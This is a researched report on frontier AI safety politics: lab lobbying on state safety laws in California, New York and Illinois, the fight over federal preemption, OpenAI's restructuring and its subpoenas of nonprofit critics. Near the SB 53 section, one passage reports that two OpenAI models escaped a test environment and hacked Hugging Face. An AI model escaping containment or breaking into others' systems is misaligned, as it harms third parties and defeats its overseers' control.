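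Andreessen Horowitz changed its argument. In 2024 it said SB 1047 would crush startups. SB 53 exempted nearly all of them, and Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, acknowledged some "thoughtful provisions" for startups. But he said the "biggest danger" was the precedent of states, rather than the federal government, taking the lead. That objection would apply to almost any state safety law, however light.

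### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York legislators had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, while California was still working on SB 53. Under the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, a large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, hire an independent auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

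Governor Kathy Hochul would not accept the bill in that form. She proposed replacing its text with wording almost identical to SB 53, California's compromise with industry, according to sources who had seen the draft and spoke to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025).

The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won some of it back. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the 72-hour deadline, a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and a new state office with broader authority than California's. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes, and signed the amended version the following March.

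The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The later version dropped the audits, the ban on unsafe releases and the whistleblower section, and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York's law ended up stricter than California's on deadlines and repeat violations, but weaker on whistleblowers.

The rewrite also changed who has to comply. The sponsors had wanted to define large developers by their spending on computing power, but the amended act uses revenue, with the same $500 million threshold as California. City & State New York noted that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little or nothing. The original test could have covered these companies, as well as Chinese developers with low revenue, but the new one exempts them from the main duties, which still apply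 to the established labs. If the labs' lobbying produced this change, it lowered a barrier to entry for their competitors.

It is uncertain how much of the rewriting was the labs' work. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the audit clause was removed after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". Gounardes complained of "tech and venture capital trying to literally write their own AI safety laws", but named no company.

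OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the act when Hochul signed it, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. By then the governor and the legislature had agreed on the rewrite, so the companies were supporting the lighter law. Their support does not show whether either would have accepted the version that legislators passed in June. Bores, whom a super PAC later spent heavily to keep out of Congress, took some comfort from the deal. He said it disproved the claim by some in the industry that SB 53 was "the ceiling on AI safety".

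### Two bills in Illinois

In February 2026 Illinois Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied even if someone had used a model to make a biological or nuclear weapon. A developer would have qualified if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

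The bill's duties were slight, and Munis (2026) noted in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that it had no means of enforcing the safety plan. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on a company's state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Experts expected the bill to fail.

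OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and backed another, SB 3261. SB 3261 would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report catastrophic risks, and made them liable for certain harms to children.

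SB 3444 offered the labs the clearest private benefit of all the bills here. It resembles the covert mode of Yandle's model, since its title presented it as a safety bill while its main provision shielded companies from claims over catastrophes. But a coalition also needs Baptists, and this shield was close to the reverse of what the sponsors of SB 1047 wanted, which was to make labs answer for catastrophes. The labs were also divided, since Anthropic opposed the shield.

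Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting the same Illinois bill. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, has much in common with the California and New York laws, but Illinois kept the independent audit requirement that both states had dropped. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and published reports. The law also goes further than California's on whistleblowers, for example by requiring quarterly summaries of their disclosures for the company's officers and directors. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

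The auditor checks only whether a company has kept to its own framework, so a company with a modest framework can pass. The law does not restore the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases that SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act contained.

Even so, parts of the industry fought the audits. Ninia Linero of TechNet told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill as it went through the legislature, according to the Springfield Business Journal, and StateScoop reported that AI safety organisations backed it too. For these two labs, on this bill, the weak alliance claim is true. The audits were the hardest part of the bill and they stayed in, so the usual explanation that a lab supports a bill once the hard parts have been removed does not fit well here.

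### The fight over preemption

In 2025, while states were writing these laws, Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, without putting comparable federal safety duties in their place. The Senate struck it out in July. In *The Flood*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht describes the alliance against it as "almost impossibly broad". Safety groups opposed the moratorium alongside labour unions, child-safety campaigners and right-wing populists.

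Most of the companies wanted some kind of federal override of state rules. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all pushed for legislation to block a patchwork, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025). Anthropic also preferred federal rules to a patchwork, but it backed SB 53 anyway, arguing that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

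On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The order did not itself cancel any state law, and Cooley advised companies that the California and New York acts would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted. By March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to act.

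In 2026, U.S. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte made a more serious offer in a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, the Great American AI Act. By Leicht's account, it would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

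Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. One, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that focused on preemption and left out the draft's safety provisions. Leicht, who admits to liking the draft, thinks the groups rejected it because they expected to get better terms by waiting, and because many of the allies they had gained in fighting the moratorium would never have traded state laws for narrow rules on frontier safety.

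This fits poorly with the weak alliance claim. Yandle had noted that industries and campaigners often both like national rules, but leading advocates fought this federal law, despite its real safety duties, because it included the override companies had long requested.

During the SB 53 debate, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage complained that OpenAI talked about federal leadership without ever stating coherent principles for federal regulation. In its policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) said it supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as steps towards a common standard. It asked Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, to create a system of independent assessment, and to track progress towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would support overriding state laws that dealt with the same risks once a "comprehensive federal framework" was in place.

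That is a narrower demand than a moratorium, because the federal duties have to come first. Its effect depends largely on what counts as comprehensive. If Congress passed something weaker than SB 315 and OpenAI accepted it as sufficient, advocates would lose the audits they had won in Illinois. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published that September, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI expected to support federal proposals that "materially" raised the safety bar. He called the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states converge on common rules that Congress later adopts.

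### Opposition, division or agreement?

The table below shows the companies' positions. A dash means that a company's position appears in none of the accounts above, though it may have one. The last row covers preemption in general because the companies' statements are not specifically about the moratorium, the executive order or the Great American AI Act.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
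|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Sought a broad exemption; welcomed the law once signed | Supported the amended bill | Registered no position | Registered no position; welcomed the law once signed | Criticised it as a precedent |
| RAISE Act (New York), as rewritten | Supported | Supported | — | — | — |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Supported | Opposed | — | — | — |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Supported | Supported | — | — | — |
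| Federal override of state AI laws | For; in 2026, once a comprehensive federal framework exists | Prefers federal rules, backs state laws meanwhile | For | For | For |

Andreessen Horowitz is the clearest example of lasting opposition, at least at the state level. Google and Meta are harder to judge. Both wanted the federal government to override the states, but it's unclear from this what federal rules they would accept.

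OpenAI's critics have made the same charge against the company. Before the June agenda came out, jeanne-s argued on a personal site that OpenAI always claims to be waiting for better regulation, so that "every concrete proposal is the wrong one". That fairly summarized OpenAI's record on the EU's AI Act, SB 1047 and SB 53, and its support for SB 3444 strengthened the suspicion. But OpenAI supported SB 315, a concrete and binding bill, before it passed.

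OpenAI endorsed four more California bills in September 2026, covering independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, children's use of chatbots, and screening by companies that synthesise genes. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and said that a recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could influence only the governor.

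The labs seem to have been split over the bills, though the split narrowed during 2026. Anthropic accepted binding state rules first, and OpenAI followed after others had settled what the rules would be. The rules both companies now accept are lighter than those the advocates originally asked for. They require companies to publish their own safety plans, report incidents and, in Illinois, pay someone to check. New York removed its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases in the March 2026 rewrite, and neither California nor Illinois has one. The two companies still disagreed about liability as late as April 2026.

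In August 2026 OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53. Two of its models had escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI wanted the state to require labs to monitor new models for such behaviour during training and testing, and to meet tougher cybersecurity standards. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of complying could create a "moat" against smaller competitors. Lehane had made a similar point in his 2025 letter, when he asked the state to exempt startups from rules that larger companies were "in a better position to bear".

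The new duties would create that kind of moat only if they applied to small firms, and SB 53 places most of its burden on companies with over $500 million in revenue. Lehane also wrote in September that federal safety requirements should not apply to startups. An advantage over OpenAI's large rivals is more plausible. The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would make Google, Anthropic and Meta accept the same delays. This is the closest any lab came, on these bills, to the bootlegger's position of wanting a stricter rule that also burdens its competitors. But OpenAI also had a good safety reason to want the rule, because its models had just broken into another company's systems. Kimura thought both explanations could be true.

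## Why did safety advocates and former employees oppose OpenAI's restructuring?

While legislators argued over rules for large AI developers, some of the same advocates were fighting over who would control OpenAI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, but by the end of 2024 it wanted to transfer its business to a company with ordinary shareholders. Former employees, law professors and a sponsor of California's safety bills tried to stop the transfer.

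### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and rule out private gain as a purpose. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its founders did not want Google, which answered to shareholders, to build AGI first. They raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, according to OpenAI (2024).

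In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from critics of the restructuring, lists the safeguards that came with the subsidiary. The nonprofit's board controlled it. OpenAI capped returns to investors and employees, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft, a key investor, had no right to AGI itself, which the nonprofit would govern. OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, also promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

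This structure mattered for safety because it made it easier for directors to shelve a profitable model that looked dangerous. In an ordinary company, they would have to justify the loss to shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit directors owed their duty to the public and could choose to earn nothing. If they put profit first, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets, could step in. The profit cap also reduced the temptation to put profit first, because beyond a certain point the extra money would go to the charity anyway. Altman himself defended the structure to the Senate in May 2023, in the testimony where he also proposed a licensing agency.

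The board's control was weaker in practice. In November 2023 it fired Altman, but he returned within days, and two board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Altman had threatened to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, and 90 percent of the staff had signed in support, according to Garrison Lovely's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025). The nonprofit could not stop them from leaving with him. Investors reportedly disliked even this limited control, and in 2024 OpenAI began planning to end it.

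### The right to criticise

Former employees first clashed with OpenAI over whether they could criticise it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that the company's exit agreement barred people who left from criticising it for the rest of their lives, and from admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

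Altman apologised in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause allowing it to do so should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. The company then told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism. But a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out, and former employees were the people best placed to tell a regulator what was happening inside a lab.

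The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published Right to Warn, an open letter that preceded the whistleblower amendments to SB 1047. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reported that the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The employees pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them were not yet covered by any law. They asked companies to accept four principles, the first of which was a promise not to use contracts to prevent criticism about risks.

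This demand applied to the whole industry, unlike the later fight over OpenAI's structure. SB 1047 would have made part of the demand law.

### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

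OpenAI argued mainly that it needed to raise more money. Large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and investors willing to fund OpenAI's effort to compete wanted conventional stock. OpenAI had long maintained that it had to be at the frontier to influence how AGI turned out, so it saw raising money as serving its mission. It also promised that the change would create one of the best-funded nonprofits in history. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group.

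Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the restructuring plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he worried that a wealthy nonprofit doing charitable work would give the corporation too much freedom to become a "normal company". He thought the mission had to shape decisions about the products themselves, including their safety measures.

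On the day OpenAI announced its plan, Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, asked a federal court for permission to file a brief supporting Musk's request to block the conversion. Musk had sued OpenAI earlier in 2024, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission, and wanted the conversion blocked while the case went on. Encode argued that the public had an interest in keeping AGI under a charity with a legal duty to put safety first, and that the directors of a public benefit corporation would owe the public no such duty. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion but allowed the case to continue.

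### The objections of April 2025

On 9 April a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt the plan. The law requires charities to use their assets for charitable purposes. Goldman reported that the coalition's main concern was that the nonprofit receive fair market value for what it gave up. More than fifty organisations eventually took part, many of them community groups with no particular history in AI safety.

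Two days later, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit their own brief in Musk's case, opposing OpenAI's attempt to have claims dismissed. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had supported SB 1047, filed it for them. They said the nonprofit mission had drawn them to OpenAI and the company was now abandoning it. The group included Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also written in favour of SB 1047.

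Those five also signed the Not For Private Gain letter of 23 April, which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. Ten of its signatories had worked at OpenAI. Others included Hinton, Russell, Lessig, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, the corporate law scholar Lucian Bebchuk, and Sunny Gandhi and Nathan Calvin of Encode.

Their legal case began with *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware ruling that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect its assets. OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefited humanity. Building AGI was one way to do this, but raising money for good causes in general was not the purpose. The signatories argued that even a fair price could not justify giving up control, because no sum would buy the nonprofit the same influence over a leading lab again.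 They compared this to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work.

This objection differs from the California coalition's argument about price. OpenAI could fix an unfair price by giving the nonprofit more shares, but that would not answer an objection to the sale itself. The letter's signatories also doubted that the nonprofit would receive anything for control, because it would get stock in exchange for its existing economic interest and OpenAI had put no separate value on the power to run the company.

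They were just as worried about enforcement. They argued that only shareholders could sue a public benefit corporation's directors over how they balanced profit and the public benefit, and that most shareholders would want more profit. Lovely reported that legal scholars had found no case in which a court held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for failing to pursue its mission.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that a nonprofit controlling a lab that had fallen behind would protect nobody. The signatories answered that staying competitive served the mission only if humanity was better off with OpenAI in the lead than with one of its rivals, which they doubted. They cited reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests, broken a promise of computing power to its safety team, and lobbied against regulation it publicly supported. They added that if the worry was China, OpenAI could offer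 its technology and staff to another American company.

That depends too much on a comparison between labs that nobody could settle. The signatories made a stronger point when they observed that OpenAI had explained why investors disliked the profit caps, but not why removing the caps meant removing the nonprofit's control.

Nisan Stiennon, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, said in a statement that "OpenAI may one day build technology that could get us all killed." NBC DFW quoted the statement when the group delivered its letter to the company's board.

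### OpenAI changes the plan

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control, a decision it attributed to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation and lose its profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one dominant effort looked likely, but did not suit a world with many AGI efforts. Because the critics had found officials who could block the restructuring, they had more power over OpenAI than over most safety bills.

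Some of them soon thought they had won less than the headlines suggested. The subsidiary's operating agreement had required its managers to put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Under the new plan, the nonprofit could choose the directors, but they would have to weigh profit against the mission. In an update for the attorneys general that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) said the plan "might be a step in the right direction" but needed more detail.

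SoftBank's finance chief told investors that "nothing has really changed" from the company's point of view. This supports the letter's argument that OpenAI could raise the money without ending nonprofit control, but it could equally mean that the remaining control was too weak to concern an investor.

OpenAI was conciliatory in public, but in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers accused the California coalition of "serious misconceptions". Lovely, who obtained the letter, counted nearly twenty mentions of Musk and quoted a claim that the critics' legal arguments echoed those of competitors who wanted OpenAI to fail. Meanwhile, OpenAI's representatives were emailing coalition members to propose a partnership. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, objected that the company was implying they worked with Musk. OpenAI later used subpoenas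 to investigate that suspicion.

In June two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, an online collection of documents and reporting on the company's governance, leadership and culture. The Tech Oversight Project had signed the April letter. The collection gave officials and journalists a single place to compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct, though it added no new legal theory.

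### What the attorneys general obtained

The two attorneys general agreed on terms with OpenAI in late October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI accepted a list of conditions and the state agreed not to object to the restructuring.

The most important condition is that on safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee must remain part of the nonprofit and can stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not serve as a director. The nonprofit appoints all the corporation's directors and can remove them.

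Other terms give the state a continuing role. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission every year and make senior executives available to Bonta's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, and must pay for any experts the state hires to review such a change. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes similar commitments to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who had begun her review a year earlier.

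Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, announced the completed deal on 28 October. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the talks had led to several changes and that OpenAI was better for them. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion and committed $25 billion to health and to making society resilient to AI.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the resulting structure with the one the critics had defended and the plan they had opposed. The table gives the main findings.

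| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit control | Over management | None | Appoints directors, can remove them, approves safety decisions |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the agreed terms |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
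| Promise to stop and assist a rival | Yes | Not by default | Yes, as part of the Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2 percent, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares |

The group called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Its largest regret was that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer excluded AGI. Under the earlier exclusion, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI. The group was pleased that the promise to stop and assist had survived, but noted that OpenAI had left it out of the corporation's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

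The critics also worried about the nonprofit's right to extra shares, which takes effect only if the corporation's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This rewards the nonprofit for the corporation's rapid growth, even when the public might need the nonprofit to be cautious.

Much depends on whether the nonprofit will use its powers, and critics had good reason to doubt that it would. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter would also sit on the corporation's board at first, and one of those seven was to leave the corporation's board within a year. Most of the Foundation's directors therefore have to supervise themselves, with annual training on which duties apply. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence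 that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman is a possible counterexample, but a weak one because he returned within days.

### Musk's trial

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He wanted both men removed and the for-profit business dismantled. Ruwitch (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised Musk it would remain a nonprofit forever. It said he sued because he could not control the company and wanted to help his own lab, xAI.

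After three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was advisory, but that Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims on 18 May. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

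Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought Musk might struggle on appeal, because the timing of his claims was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. The verdict did not change the conditions the attorneys general had already obtained.

### Rival labs on the critics' side

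OpenAI complained that its critics were helping its competitors, and the opposition does look rather like a small version of Yandle's coalition of Baptists and bootleggers, except that its target was a frontier lab. Musk owned a rival lab, and Meta had also opposed the conversion in December 2024. Both stood to gain if OpenAI struggled to raise money. The advocates wanted the same decision from the same officials for moral reasons, and Encode and the former employees had filed briefs on Musk's side in court.

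There is little sign of anything closer than that. Not For Private Gain told Lovely that it was independent of OpenAI's other critics, had taken no money from competitors, and had no one working for a competitor among those who signed its letters. OpenAI's spokesperson had suggested to Goldman that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. The group replied that none of those who signed the letter did, but it did not say where the people who wrote the court brief without signing the letter worked.

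The dispute is strong evidence against the strong alliance claim in OpenAI's case. People moved from the lab into advocacy, as we would expect if that claim were true, but they used what they had learned there to oppose their former employer before a judge and two attorneys general. Encode also opposed OpenAI while it was sponsoring safety bills. We can't infer much from this about Anthropic or Google, because their corporate structures were not in dispute.

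We also can't learn much about the weak claim from this dispute, because it was over one company's governance and nobody was proposing a rule for other companies. OpenAI and AI safety organisations both backed Illinois's SB 315 a few months later, despite their disagreement over who should control the company.

Control of the company could still affect which laws it supports. Not For Private Gain objected that the directors' duty to put the mission first did not explicitly cover lobbying, so the directors may consider shareholders' interests when OpenAI takes a position on a bill. The older structure did not guarantee support for safety bills either, since OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while the nonprofit was still fully in charge.

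## Why did OpenAI subpoena its nonprofit critics?

OpenAI's lawyers had hinted to California's attorney general that some of its critics were helping Musk. In August 2025 the company began using Musk's lawsuit to look for proof. Each side in an American lawsuit can send outsiders who may hold relevant documents a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. By late October, at least seven nonprofits had said that OpenAI had subpoenaed them, and all seven had criticised its restructuring.

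### What OpenAI demanded

Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, names the seven nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed. Encode had sponsored SB 53, and the Midas Project had helped publish the OpenAI Files. The others were Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), the campaign group Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI.

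*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode in early August, one for the organisation and one for its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy brought his to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. On 19 August a process server knocked at the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee. Johnston was travelling and received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for his organisation. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, also received a personal subpoena in August, and the institute received one on 2 October.

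OpenAI's Jason Kwon later published the nine requests to Encode, and *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is hostile to the company, transcribes them. Six concerned possible links to Musk or other outside parties, or attempts to buy OpenAI. For example, OpenAI asked whether Musk had helped to found Encode, given it money or had a hand in an open letter about the restructuring. Two of the six also covered Encode's dealings with Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and the Future of Life Institute over OpenAI. Encode would therefore have had to hand over messages it exchanged with another safety group about OpenAI, even if Musk had nothing to do with them.

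The other three requests required no link to a competitor. One was for the name of every funder, with amounts and dates. Another was for all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or possible changes to it. The third covered everything about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin said this would have included his private texts and emails with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, while the legislature was still debating the bill.

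OpenAI's subpoena to Johnston asked for the names of all the Midas Project's funders and everything the group had on OpenAI's structure, but did not mention SB 53. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. The material behind the OpenAI Files included confidential conversations with former staff, so complying fully could have exposed them to the company they had criticised. OpenAI reportedly asked LASST for its communications about the vetoed SB 1047 and about AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

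### OpenAI's explanation

Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 before telling his story on 10 October. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he had not wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

Kwon replied the same day that OpenAI was defending itself against Musk, who he said wanted to damage the company for his own financial benefit. He said Encode had filed in support of Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and he thought it strange for a safety organisation to take Musk's side. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a "commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He called the subpoena a routine step. In a second post, he said that it was standard to ask for "all"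 documents about SB 53 and that lawyers on each side then negotiate a narrower request. He also disputed that the visit was a surprise, saying he had been told that the process server called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary accusing the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them". She wanted to know whether their backers owned shares in OpenAI's competitors.

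OpenAI had a legal reason to ask its critics about Musk. In its April counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of making it "his project to take down OpenAI", and secret payments from him to its critics would have been evidence of that. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later helped with the Not For Private Gain letter, accepted that the company could seek such evidence from third parties. But he said the requests had to be narrow and well founded, and he thought OpenAI's were neither.

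Kwon's explanation is most plausible for Encode, which had at least taken part in the case. But Encode was never a party; it filed an amicus brief, in which an outsider advises the court on a legal question. Page said that nonprofits do this all the time and that it is highly unusual to subpoena them for it. Delaware's attorney general had filed an amicus brief too. Page also said that Encode's brief contained information about its funding. Kwon may have been right that Encode had not "fully" disclosed its funding, but OpenAI could have started with the information in the brief before asking for every donor.

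LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had not filed briefs in the case, according to Page. Kwon justified pursuing groups other than Encode on the basis that they had run campaigns "backing [Musk's] opposition to OpenAI's restructure". That treats opposing the restructuring as grounds for suspecting a tie to Musk, although its many critics had given their own reasons. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise.

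James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant to the lawsuit, because the links were so speculative. He thought the approach might suit a fight between two giant companies but was "really oppressive" when used against nonprofits.

### What the court decided

No known ruling settled whether the nonprofits had to comply, but the court did limit OpenAI's wider search for evidence about its rivals. A judge had allowed the company to investigate Musk's attempts to acquire it, but said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that by the end of the month a magistrate judge had blocked further inquiry into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any part Meta had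 played in it, leaving those questions for later in the case.

The judge postponed a line of inquiry without finding that the subpoenas to nonprofits were improper, so some of OpenAI's critics overstate the decision when they present it as a rebuke over those subpoenas. But the judge was already worried about the scale of OpenAI's requests, which undercuts Kwon's description of the subpoenas as routine.

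Encode formally objected and handed over no documents, saying Musk did not fund it. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. According to Kwon, Encode's side denied having some of the material and refused to respond to other requests, and the period for gathering evidence then closed. Johnston also avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for.

### The cost to the critics

A subpoena can be expensive even for an organisation that hands over very little. Its lawyers must search its records, negotiate, and perhaps ask a judge to cancel the demand. Encode had three full-time employees and found lawyers who would work for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoenas, every insurer he approached refused, which he called "another way of constraining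 speech". At least one said it refused because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

The subpoenas also drew attention away from the restructuring while the attorneys general were still deciding whether to allow it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that the public got "a story about the subpoenas" instead of the more important one, about who would control OpenAI's charitable assets.

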